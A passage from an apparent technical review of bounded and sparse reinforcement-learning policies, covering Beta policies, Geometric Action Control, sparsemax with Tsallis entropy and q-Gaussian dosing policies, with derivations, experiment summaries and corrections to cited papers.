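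where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. If both shape parameters equal 1, every action is equally likely. If both exceed 1, the density has a single peak and falls to zero at the limits. If both are below 1, it piles up at the two ends. Implementations often force a single peak by computing each parameter as $1+\ln(1+e^x)$, where $x$ is the network's raw output.

The gradient compares each draw with what the policy produces on average:

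$$\frac{\partial\ln\pi}{\partial\alpha} = \ln z - \mathbb{E}[\ln z], \qquad \frac{\partial\ln\pi}{\partial\beta} = \ln(1-z) - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1-z)]$$

A good action near the top of the range therefore raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\beta$. Every sampled action lies within the allowed range, so the clipping bias disappears. Liu and colleagues also note that, on a range from $-h$ to $h$, the variance of a single-peaked Beta cannot exceed $h^2/3$, the variance of a uniform policy. Such a policy therefore cannot widen without limit, as a Gaussian can.

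A single-peaked Beta has to be narrow when its centre is close to a limit. In *Exciting Action*, Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) give formulas that convert a desired mean and standard deviation into shape parameters, along with the largest standard deviation that keeps one peak. For a mean action of 0.9, that maximum is about 0.095. A Beta can have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, with $\alpha \approx 1.06$ and $\beta \approx 0.056$, but about three-quarters of its draws exceed 0.99.

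It is unclear how much the single peak matters in practice. *CaRL* (2025), a study of simulated driving, compared shape parameters restricted to values above 1 with parameters allowed anywhere above 0. Both versions had a driving score of 41 and completed 94% of their routes.

Beta policies are also harder to combine with Soft Actor-Critic, which differentiates sampled actions with respect to the policy's parameters. A Gaussian sample can be written as $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, which is easy to differentiate, but a Beta sample has no equally simple formula. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) solves this by holding a sample's percentile fixed and calculating how far the sample moves when $\alpha$ or $\beta$ changes.

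### Experiments with Beta policies

Deep learning work on Beta policies goes back to 2017, when Chou and colleagues tried them with two then state-of-the-art algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and ACER. On simulated continuous control tasks, the Beta policy learned faster and scored higher than a Gaussian with both algorithms.

In 2021, Petrazzini and Antonelo repeated the comparison with PPO. In the lunar landing task, Beta agents averaged 273.6 when they sampled actions, about 55 points more than the Gaussian agents, and 267.0 when they took the mean action, about 41 points more. Two of the five Beta agents reached the passing score of 200 in all 100 test episodes, while the best Gaussian agent did so in 92.

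The 63% improvement in success rate that the abstract reports for car racing is weaker evidence than it appears, because success means scoring at least 900 and both kinds of agent scored close to that. In the paper's comparison with other methods, Beta averaged 913 and Gaussian averaged 897. The two also learned at similar speeds on this task. The gap between them was large only in the tests with the mean action described earlier.

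Geiß and colleagues found no such advantage on a much larger problem. They trained a simulated human body with 92 muscles to copy recorded walking and running, using 15 random seeds per method. The ordinary Gaussian did best on both tasks, although they had expected bounded policies to help because the simulator clips muscle signals. In walking, the Gaussian, the squashed Gaussian and a Beta defined by its mean all reached about 800 out of a possible 1,000. The usual Beta, whose network outputs the shape parameters directly, never performed adequately, even after further tuning.

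With a standard entropy bonus, the Gaussian's mean did drift outward, and the muscles switched almost entirely between fully on and fully off. Geiß and colleagues fixed this without bounding the policy. One method subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with the square of an action's distance outside the allowed range. Another penalised policies that gave low density to parts of that range. Both clearly improved the final results, and the density penalty added about 200 points in running. Keeping the mean inside the range may therefore matter more than the choice of distribution.

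The 2025 skateboarding robot is the strongest evidence for a Beta policy on real hardware, though the study was small. Liu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot got on and off the board at least once, travelled more than 5 metres and avoided abrupt movements. The paper reports five trials per terrain in one passage and ten in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian failed because rewards were rare early in training, which led the policy to widen its search until it spent much of its time at the limits of the action range. The robot used the mean of the Beta distribution rather than sampling from it, so its success came from what the policy had learned and not from safer random draws.

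*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests many more settings on a simpler problem, with over 33,000 experiments on a simulated pump controller based on a real water treatment plant. In each trial, the agent chose three parameters for a conventional controller, which then ran the pump for 55 seconds. Gaussian policies with pathwise gradients were among the least reliable combinations, while bounded policies with adaptive update schedules worked well across a wide range of settings. The task has no changing state, so the results cannot show how the policies compare when one decision affects the next.

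### Geometric Action Control

Lin's Geometric Action Control drops the explicit probability distribution. In each state, the network outputs a direction $d$, which is a vector of length 1 with one component per motor, and a number $\kappa$. A weight $w = 1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$ then mixes $d$ with a completely random direction $\xi$, and the method rescales the result to a length $r$:

$$a = r\,\frac{w\,d+(1-w)\,\xi}{\left\|w\,d+(1-w)\,\xi\right\|}$$

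A larger $\kappa$ means less noise. The resulting action density has no usable expression, so methods that need $\ln\pi$, such as PPO, cannot use this policy directly. Lin trains the policy as in Soft Actor-Critic, by backpropagating through the action, but replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty on $\kappa$.

The construction does not always keep actions in range. Lin's default length is 2.5, and a six-component vector of that length must have at least one component with an absolute value of at least $2.5/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.02$. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six motors, every action therefore exceeds the ±1 limit on at least one motor and still has to be clipped.

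When $w$ is above one half, the noise can turn the action away from $d$ by at most $\arcsin((1-w)/w)$, which is about 10 degrees at $w = 0.85$, a typical value according to Lin. In any one state, the policy therefore gives zero probability to every direction outside a narrow cone around $d$, although the cone moves as training changes $d$. The policy also excludes small actions, because every action has the same fixed length.

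Using five seeds per task, Lin compared the method with Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, which adds noise to a deterministic policy. The table gives average returns, and higher is better.

| Task | Geometric Action Control | Soft Actor-Critic | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12,750 | 12,540 | 12,208 |
| Walker2d | 5,165 | 5,152 | 4,457 |
| Humanoid | 5,823 | 5,717 | 5,819 |
| Ant | 5,633 | 4,094 | 3,531 |
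| Hopper | 1,952 | 2,094 | 2,896 |
| Pusher | −32 | −23 | −27 |

The leads on the first three tasks are under 2%, which is less than the variation between seeds. The gain on Ant is clear, but Lin changed $r$ to 1.0 for that task. Lin attributes the poor results on Hopper and Pusher to the preference for actions of a fixed length.

A variant that learns a separate scale for each motor did better on some tasks from a second collection. On a four-legged running task, it scored 638, compared with 301 for Soft Actor-Critic and 576 for TD3. Reducing $r$ from 2.5 to 1.5 on HalfCheetah cut the return by 43%, although Lin describes the method as insensitive to $r$. Designers who use the method therefore still have to choose the action scale carefully.

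### What a fixed range leaves open

A fixed range is the same in every state, so an action inside it can still be dangerous. Turning a car's steering wheel all the way is normal when parking but disastrous at motorway speed, and a range narrow enough for the motorway would make parking impossible. Liu and colleagues' robot kept every command within its limits and still failed in 20% of trials on slopes and 40% on uneven ground. Limits that change with the state can allow sharp turns when parking and prevent them at speed, but someone has to work out what those limits should be.

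Squashed, truncated and Beta policies can still reach every part of the range. If the range matches what the hardware can do, the agent loses no useful exploration, because the excluded actions were never available. If the designer sets a tighter range, it may exclude the best action.

For the same reason, these policies rule out little. In the earlier dosing example, harm began 1.5 units from the ideal dose, and the Gaussian had a 55% chance of causing it at least once in 1,000 decisions. If the designer instead uses a Beta policy with the same mean and standard deviation, and allows deviations of up to 2 units, the chance falls to about 9%, because a Beta's density drops faster near its limits. Narrowing the range to 1.5 units would reduce the chance to zero, but the designer would already have to know where harm begins.

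## Sparse policies over a finite set of actions: Tsallis entropy and sparsemax

When the set of actions is finite, replacing the Shannon entropy bonus with a Tsallis entropy bonus can produce a policy that excludes actions based on their estimated values rather than a range fixed in advance. The physicist Constantino Tsallis introduced this family of entropies in 1988, and researchers call the resulting policy sparsemax. Kyungjae Lee, Sungjoon Choi and Songhwai Oh developed the theory for sequential decisions in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*.

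### A bonus with a finite slope

The Shannon bonus pays the agent $-\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ for taking action $a$, an amount that grows without limit as the action becomes rarer. Lee, Choi and Oh replace it with $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi(a \mid s))$, which never exceeds one half. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the new bonus is

$$W(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\pi(a \mid s)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2\Big)$$

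Like Shannon entropy, $W$ is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. With $n$ actions, its maximum is $(n-1)/(2n)$.

Each action contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\pi(1-\pi)$ to $W$. The slope of this term at $\pi = 0$ is one half, whereas for Shannon entropy it is infinite. Because the slope is finite, giving a sufficiently poor action any probability lowers the expected reward by more than it raises the bonus. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, in general, a bonus with an infinite slope at zero can't produce a sparse optimal policy.

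### The best policy as a projection

Suppose that the action values in a state are fixed, and divide each by the temperature to get a scaled value $x_a = Q(s,a)/\tau$. Dividing the whole objective by $\tau$ and completing the square gives

$$\sum_a \pi_a x_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_a \pi_a^2\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a x_a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (\pi_a - x_a)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, so the best policy is the list of probabilities with the smallest squared distance to the list of scaled values, $x$. The scaled values usually aren't valid probabilities themselves, because some may be negative and they need not sum to 1. The valid lists of probabilities form the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. The best policy is the point in the simplex nearest to $x$, called the projection of $x$ onto the simplex. It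 often lies on an edge or corner, where at least one action has probability zero.

To find the point, consider moving a sliver of probability from action $b$ to action $a$. The objective changes at the rate $(x_a-\pi_a)-(x_b-\pi_b)$. At the best policy no such move helps, so $x_a - \pi_a$ must equal the same number $c$ for every action in the support, and $x_a$ can't exceed $c$ for any other action. This gives

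$$\pi(a \mid s) = \max(x_a - c,\ 0), \qquad c = \frac{\sum_{a \in S} x_a - 1}{K}$$

where $S$ is the support and $K$ is the number of actions in it. The formula for the threshold $c$ follows from the probabilities summing to 1.

### Which actions stay in the support

The threshold depends on the support, so a program has to find the support first. It sorts the scaled values from highest to lowest and keeps the $i$th action if

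$$1 + i\,x_{(i)} > \sum_{j=1}^{i} x_{(j)}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(x_{(j)} - x_{(i)}\big) < 1$$

In the second form, the $i$th action is in the support when the gaps between it and each better action add up to less than 1, or less than $\tau$ in units of reward. The number of better actions therefore matters as well as the distance to the best one. If only one action is better, the $i$th action stays in the support when the gap is less than $\tau$, but if ten actions are better by the same amount, that gap must be less than $\tau/10$.

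Suppose four actions have scaled values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0. Sparsemax gives an action positive probability only if its gaps to all higher-valued actions add up to less than 1. The second action has a single gap of 0.2, so it keeps positive probability. The third has gaps of 0.8 and 0.6, which total 1.4, and the fourth has a total of 5, so both get zero. The threshold is $c = (1.0+0.8-1)/2 = 0.4$, and the resulting probabilities are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the same actions probabilities of about 0.42, 0.34, 0.19 and 0.06.

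Raising the temperature shrinks every gap by the same factor. The third action regains positive probability when the temperature rises by a factor of more than 1.4, and the fourth when it rises by a factor of more than 5. If the temperature falls to a fifth of its original value or lower, only the best action keeps positive probability.

| Temperature, relative to the example | Sparsemax | Softmax |
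|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01, 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.19, 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10, 0 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.23, 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.24, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.25, 0.20 |

The temperature thus controls both how many actions sparsemax gives nonzero probability and how evenly it spreads probability among them, whereas in softmax it controls only the evenness.

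### Two meanings of q

Papers use the letter $q$ for two different numbers in this theory, and sparsemax is "q = 2" in some and "q = 0" in others. The general Tsallis entropy, with its index written as $p$ to avoid the clash, is

$$S_p(\pi) = \frac{k}{p-1}\Big(1-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^p\Big)$$

Setting $p = 2$ and $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the bonus $W$. With $k = 1$, the formula approaches Shannon entropy as $p$ approaches 1. Lee, Choi and Oh call their case "q = 2" because they index the entropy. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) do the same in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*.

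Other papers index the function that turns values into probabilities, the q-exponential:

$$\exp_q(x) = \max\big(0,\ 1+(1-q)x\big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The q-exponential becomes the ordinary exponential as $q$ approaches 1. Zhu and colleagues explain that a bonus with entropy index $p$ leads to a policy built from the q-exponential with $q = 2-p$, so they list sparsemax under $q = 0$. At $q = 0$, the q-exponential is $\max(0, 1+x)$, the line cut off at zero that appears in the sparsemax formula. From here on, $q$ is the index of the exponential, so softmax has $q = 1$, sparsemax has $q = 0$, and the sparse q-Gaussian for continuous actions also has $q = 0$.

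A recent survey, *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026), mixes up the two. It writes the policy as $\exp_q$ of the scaled action values and describes $q = 2$ as the sparse case. But by its own definition, $\exp_2(x)$ equals $1/(1-x)$ for $x$ below 1, which never reaches zero, so the formula as written does not give a sparse policy.

Da Costa and Modenesi point out that the constant $k$ can also cause errors. If one paper uses $k = 1$ and another uses $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the first paper's bonus is twice as large, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. In the four-action example, that change alone would give the third action nonzero probability again.

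Indices between 0 and 1 give policies between sparsemax and softmax. With $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $k = 1/p$, the four actions get about 0.52, 0.38, 0.10 and 0. According to *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the threshold may have no closed formula for most indices. This helps explain why sparsemax is popular. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) derives an approximate threshold for other indices. It also shows that the index and the temperature can be used interchangeably to control how many actions get zero probability, so a designer can keep sparsemax and adjust only the temperature.

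### The sparse Bellman equation

In a sequence of decisions, an action's value includes the rewards and bonuses that the agent will collect later. A Bellman equation expresses this by defining the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Substituting the sparsemax policy into the objective gives the value of a state:

$$V(s) = \tau\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a\in S}\left(x_a^2 - c^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

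Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Without a bonus, $V(s)$ would be the highest action value in the state, and the sparse bonus raises it slightly. In the four-action example, the highest scaled value is 1.0 and the bracket comes to 1.16, the sum of 0.92 in expected value and 0.24 in bonus. The corresponding figure for softmax is 1.88.

If the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, it can solve the equation by sparse value iteration, which starts with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replaces it with the values computed from the right-hand sides. Lee, Choi and Oh prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single solution. At $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 459 rounds.

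An agent that doesn't know the rules can learn from samples using sparse Q-learning. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. Lee, Choi and Oh say that the convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning also applies to sparse Q-learning. However, that proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, which a sparsemax policy doesn't guarantee.

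Nachum and colleagues developed a method that learns from multi-step sequences of experience, including those gathered by other policies. With softmax, an action's value can be computed exactly from its probability and the state's value, since $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)$. The method can therefore check whether the learned values, the policy and the observed rewards agree along any recorded path. If they agree fully, the policy is optimal for the regularised problem.

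Under sparsemax, an action with zero probability has a value at or below the threshold, but the probability doesn't show how far below. For each excluded action, the method therefore has to learn an extra non-negative number to account for this difference. It also has to learn another unknown for each state. Even full agreement guarantees only that the policy's regularised value is within $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ of the best.

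### How much reward each bonus costs

A policy that maximises reward plus bonus generally earns less reward than one that maximises reward alone. Lee, Choi and Oh bound the loss in two steps. The best total of reward and bonus is at least as high as the best reward alone, because the bonus is never negative. The regularised policy achieves that total, so its reward can fall short only by the amount of bonus it collects. The bonus is at most $\tau(n-1)/2n$ per step for the sparse version and $\tau\ln n$ for the Shannon version. Adding up all future steps with discounting multiplies both by $1/(1-\gamma)$:

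$$\text{sparse loss} \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2n}, \qquad \text{softmax loss} \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\ln n$$

The table gives values for the bounds, and its last two columns use $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. With this $\gamma$, the highest possible discounted total is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Actions | $(n-1)/2n$ | $\ln n$ | Bound on sparse loss | Bound on softmax loss |
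|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 4.5 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 6.91 | 5.0 | 69.1 |

The loss from softmax can grow with the number of actions, as its bound suggests. Suppose one action is better than each of the others by $5\tau$. Softmax chooses it 94% of the time when there are 10 actions, but only 13% of the time when there are 1,000, because the small probabilities of the other 999 add up. The average loss per decision is then $4.35\tau$. Sparsemax always chooses the best action in both cases.

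For a single decision with many actions, the sparse bound is also about twice as large as necessary. Within the support, differences in value equal $\tau$ times the differences in probability, so the expected loss is $\tau\left(\pi_{\max} - \sum_a\pi_a^2\right)$, where $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the best action. This can't exceed $\tau(\pi_{\max}-\pi_{\max}^2)$, which is at most $\tau/4$.

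A sparsemax policy can avoid losing any reward. If the temperature is no higher than the smallest gap in any state between the original optimal values of the best and second-best actions, the ordinary optimal policy solves the sparse Bellman equation. However, the sparsemax policy is then deterministic, so it does not explore. A softmax policy loses some reward at every positive temperature unless all actions are equally good.

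The main weakness of the comparison is that it uses the same temperature for both bonuses. With 1,000 actions, the largest possible Shannon bonus is about 14 times the largest sparse one, so a softmax policy at one-fourteenth of the temperature has about the same bound as the sparse policy. The theory therefore shows that a designer has to lower the softmax temperature as the number of actions grows to keep the same guarantee, not that a well-tuned softmax policy must get less reward.

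### Experiments with many actions

Lee, Choi and Oh first checked the bounds on a simulated unicycle that had to reach one point while avoiding another. They solved the problem exactly for increasingly fine sets of actions. The loss from the sparse bonus levelled off, while the loss from the Shannon bonus grew logarithmically. Both losses stayed below their bounds.

With 25 actions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 100 increased the share of actions in the sparse policy's support from 24% to 99%. The paper reports a range of 79% to 100% for softmax. A softmax policy has full support by definition, so the 79% figure presumably comes from rounding or a cutoff for tiny probabilities.

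They then tested learning on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and moving an arm to a target (Reacher), each with four levels of detail in the action set. Combining three ways of exploring (sparsemax, softmax and ε-greedy), three ways of updating the values and three temperatures (0.01, 0.1 and 1) gave 27 methods. They also tested DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

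On the pendulum task, four of the best five methods explored with sparsemax, although most of the five reached the maximum return of 1,000. Sparsemax needed fewer episodes to reach a return of 980. On the arm task, it scored slightly higher than ε-greedy and learned faster. No method that explored with softmax made the top five there. DDPG did poorly on both tasks, which Lee, Choi and Oh attribute to too few training episodes. The evidence is fairly weak, because each result averages only three runs and the main comparison selects the best five of 28 methods.

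Nachum and colleagues tested the effect of the number of actions more directly. Their agents read characters from a tape or grid and had to copy, reverse, repeat or de-duplicate them, or add two numbers. Each correct character earned a reward of 1, and a wrong one ended the episode. Larger alphabets meant more actions, so the researchers ran each task with four alphabet sizes. They tuned the temperature separately for each method and task. Averaged over five runs, softmax did better with small alphabets, but its lead shrank as the alphabet grew, and sparsemax was clearly ahead with large ones.

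Nachum and colleagues tuned the temperatures, so this result partly answers the objection to the theoretical comparison. But the tasks suit sparse policies, because one wrong character ends the episode. An agent that has learned a 30-character answer but still gives wrong characters a total probability of 1% at each step finishes only 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that softmax did better with small alphabets because more of the actions were worth exploring and mistakes did less harm.

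In a second experiment, each of HalfCheetah's six motors could apply one of either three or five torques, which makes 729 or 15,625 possible combinations. The sparse method learned faster and earned more reward over five runs. Its policy soon became nearly deterministic, while the softmax policy's most likely action rarely had an average probability above 0.75. At 0.75, a softmax agent would take some other action on about 250 of an episode's 1,000 steps.

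Much of that gain might come from less randomness alone. For HalfCheetah, the paper lists a search over two learning rates but none over temperatures, so a softmax policy with a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap. The sparse method also did worse than an existing algorithm that works with continuous torques, which Nachum and colleagues attribute to the coarse set of torques the sparse method could choose from.

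### Later theory of regularised decision processes

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) showed that many properties of the sparse bonus do not depend on its particular form. It replaces the bonus with $-\Omega(\pi)$, where $\Omega$ is any strongly convex function, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each such function gives a unique best policy and a Bellman equation that value iteration can solve. If $\Omega$ always lies between $L$ and $U$, the loss of reward is at most $(U-L)/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\Omega$ to minus $\tau$ times the Shannon entropy, or to $-\tau W$, gives the two bounds above.

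Geist and colleagues also studied the effect of errors in the values, which occur in any practical program. Their bound on the damage has the same form with or without a regulariser, "no better nor worse" in their words, so it doesn't explain why regularised algorithms do well in experiments. They suggest that more random policies may reduce some of the constants in the bound, which would favour softmax over sparsemax at the same temperature. They leave open which regulariser suits which problem.

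*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a policy's regularised value equals its worst-case value when an opponent may alter the rewards within a set determined by the regulariser. When the regulariser is the sparse bonus, one of the opponent's best choices is to lower each action's reward by $\tau$ times that action's probability and add the same constant to every reward, so a policy that relies on a single action loses the most.

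Geist and colleagues also show how to avoid the permanent loss of reward by penalising each new policy for moving away from the previous one, instead of rewarding randomness. With exact calculations, the average loss over $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. The sparse version uses half the squared distance between the two policies as the penalty, so each update adds the old probabilities to the scaled values before projecting onto the simplex. In the four-action example, starting from 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 and keeping the values fixed, each round moves 0.1 of probability from the second action to the first, and after four rounds the policy always takes the best action.

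The Shannon version uses the KL divergence as the penalty and multiplies each old probability by $\exp(x_a)$ before rescaling, so an action with zero probability at the start of a round can never return. The sparse version can bring an action back if its estimated value rises far enough. Under the deterministic policy in the example, an excluded action returns as soon as its estimated value exceeds that of the action in use.

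## Sparse policies over continuous actions: the q-Gaussian and regions of near-optimal actions

Sparsemax sorts a finite list of actions, which is impossible when a dose or torque can take any value in a range. The same kind of bonus still produces a sparse policy over such a range, giving zero density to every action whose estimated value falls below a threshold. If the value curve is a parabola, this policy is a q-Gaussian, a bell-shaped density that ends at a finite distance from its centre. Li and colleagues used this result to build a method for choosing drug doses.

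### The q-Gaussian density

The q-Gaussian replaces the exponential in the Gaussian formula with the q-exponential. For $q$ below 1, its density is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2k\sigma^2}\right)^{k}, \qquad Z = \sigma\sqrt{2\pi k}\;\frac{\Gamma(k+1)}{\Gamma(k+1.5)}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

(Zhu and colleagues print $Z$ without the 2 under the root, which would make the total probability 1.41 instead of 1.) The density reaches zero at a distance $\ell$ from the centre:

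$$\ell = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-q}}$$

The standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2/(5-3q)}$, which equals $\sigma$ only at $q=1$. The table shows where the support ends and how much of a Gaussian with the same standard deviation lies beyond that point.

| $q$ | Edge, in units of $\sigma$ | Edge, in standard deviations | Gaussian probability beyond the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2.5% |
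| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 4.80 | 0.0002% |
| 1 | No edge | No edge | – |

For $q$ between 1 and 3, the density is positive everywhere and has heavy tails. Student's t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom is the q-Gaussian with $q = (3+\nu)/(1+\nu)$.

For a single action dimension and $q$ below 1, the q-Gaussian is a symmetric Beta distribution rescaled to the interval from $\mu-\ell$ to $\mu+\ell$. At $q=0$, both of its shape parameters are 2.

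The hard edge causes trouble for ordinary policy gradients. The slope of the log-density with respect to the centre is

$$\frac{\partial\ln\pi}{\partial\mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(a-\mu)^2/\ell^2}$$

The second factor grows without limit as the action approaches the edge. At $q=0$, actions near the edge are sampled often enough that this slope has infinite variance, so a few of them can dominate an update.

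### Drawing actions

The link to the Beta distribution makes actions simple to sample. A program draws $z$ from a Beta distribution with both shape parameters equal to $(2-q)/(1-q)$ and returns $\mu+\ell(2z-1)$.

For $N$ action dimensions, *Sparse Continuous Distributions and Fenchel-Young Losses* (2021) gives a method that picks a random direction and then a distance $r$ from the centre. If $R$ is the largest possible distance, the rule for the distance is

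$$\frac{r^2}{R^2} \sim \text{Beta}\left(\frac{N}{2},\ \frac{2-q}{1-q}\right)$$

The program then stretches the result to match the spread in each dimension. Zhu and colleagues print the two Beta parameters in the opposite order. With a one-dimensional action and $q=0$, that order would double the standard deviation and make actions near the edges the most common.

The support of this joint distribution is an ellipsoid. With six motors, it fills about 8% of the box around it, so the policy excludes most combinations in which several motors are far from their centres at once. Six separate q-Gaussians would cover the whole box.

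A third method needs only two uniform random numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, between 0 and 1. It comes from Thistleton, Marsh and colleagues, in *Generalized Box-Müller Method for Generating q-Gaussian Random Deviates*, and works for every $q$ below 3. At $q=0$ it gives

$$x = \sqrt{3\left(1-u_1^{2/3}\right)}\,\cos(2\pi u_2)$$

which lies between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$ and needs only shifting and rescaling. Replacing the cosine with a sine gives a second draw, but the two are not independent. For $q$ below 1, the pair always falls inside a circle, so a large first value forces the second to be small.

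### A threshold on the value curve

Li and colleagues derive their policy from action values by changing the Bellman equation. Their "quasi-optimal" operator replaces the highest action value in a state with

$$\mathcal{B}_\lambda V(s) = \max_\pi \int \Big[Q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\,\pi(a \mid s)\big(1-\pi(a \mid s)\big)\Big]\,da$$

(This report uses $\lambda$ for the paper's $\mu$, because $\mu$ here is the centre of a policy.) The second term is the sparse bonus of Lee, Choi and Oh with a density in place of probabilities, and $\lambda$ corresponds to half their temperature.

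The solution has the same form as sparsemax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-c\big)}{2\lambda}$$

The threshold $c$ is the height of the horizontal line for which the area above the line and below the value curve equals $2\lambda$. The actions where the curve is above the line form the support, and the density at each one is proportional to the curve's height above the line. A value curve that falls from its peak in two straight lines therefore gives a triangular policy.

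The same picture gives a test for a single action. The policy keeps action $a$ if

$$\int_{a':\,Q(s,a')>Q(s,a)} \big[Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\big]\,da' < 2\lambda$$

Sparsemax applies the same test but sums over better actions instead of integrating. The inequality in the published rule is reversed, which would keep the poor actions and exclude the good ones.

Because the test uses an area, the right $\lambda$ depends on the units of the action. Changing the unit of a dose from grams to milligrams makes every area 1,000 times as large, so $\lambda$ has to grow by the same factor to leave the policy unchanged.

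If the value curve has several peaks, the support can consist of separate regions. Suppose the value of a dose $a$ is the larger of $-(a-2)^2$ and $-0.75-(a-6)^2$, which peak at doses of 2 and 6. At $\lambda=0.75$, the threshold is −1. The policy chooses a dose between 1 and 3 with probability 8/9 and a dose between 5.5 and 6.5 with probability 1/9. It never chooses a dose between 3 and 5.5, whereas a single q-Gaussian that covered both regions would. Below $\lambda \approx 0.43$, the second region disappears.

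### When the value curve is a parabola

Suppose the value falls off as $Q(s,a) = -\alpha(a-m)^2$ around a best action $m$. By symmetry, the support runs from $m-\ell$ to $m+\ell$, and the threshold is $-\alpha\ell^2$. The area between the parabola and the threshold is $\tfrac{4}{3}\alpha\ell^3$. Setting it equal to $2\lambda$ gives

$$\ell = \left(\frac{3\lambda}{2\alpha}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{3}{4\ell}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{(a-m)^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

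This is the q-Gaussian with $q=0$. If the value is minus the squared deviation from the best dose, so that $\alpha=1$ and $m=0$, and if $\lambda=2/3$, then $\ell=1$ and the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0.75\,(1-a^2) \quad\text{for } -1\le a\le 1$$

This curve is the Epanechnikov kernel, which statisticians use to smooth data. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{5}\approx 0.447$, the same as in the earlier dosing example. A Gaussian with that standard deviation puts 2.5% of its probability outside the range.

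Li and colleagues print the density formula with its signs reversed. In this example, their version gives $\max(0,\ 0.75a^2-0.75)$, which is zero for every good dose and grows without limit for bad ones. It also puts the centre at $-m$ instead of $m$. Their formula for the edges of the support is correct and agrees with the derivation above.

Increasing $\lambda$ widens the support, but doubling the width requires making $\lambda$ eight times larger. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the single best action. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, a policy over a bounded range approaches a uniform one. The width also depends on the curvature $\alpha$, but not on how certain the estimate of the curve is, so the same fitted parabola gives the same region whether it is a confident estimate or a guess based on ten patients.

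The formula also doesn't account for limits on the action. If the best dose is closer than $\ell$ to the maximum allowed, the support extends beyond the maximum, and a program still has to truncate it.

### How much the bonus distorts the values

With finitely many actions, the sparse bonus is never negative, which gave a simple bound on the lost reward. A density can exceed 1, however, so here the bonus $\lambda(1-\pi)$ can become negative. Li and colleagues therefore assume that no policy's density exceeds some constant $C$, and they prove that

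$$\lambda(1-C) \;\le\; \mathcal{B}_\lambda V(s)-\mathcal{B}V(s) \;\le\; \lambda$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the ordinary Bellman operator. The lower limit holds only if $\mathcal{B}$ also takes its maximum over policies with density at most $C$, because a policy that always takes one action has infinite density. In the example above, the best single action has value 0 and the new operator gives 0.067. With $C = 0.75$, the highest density that the policy reaches, the printed lower limit would be 0.167.

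For a fixed $C$, the distortion shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does, but the bound on it grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ over many decisions. One simulation used $\lambda=0.1$, $C=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, for which the bound allows a state's value to be up to 4 too low or 1 too high. Discounted returns in that simulation ranged from roughly −6 to 0, so the bound gives little practical assurance.

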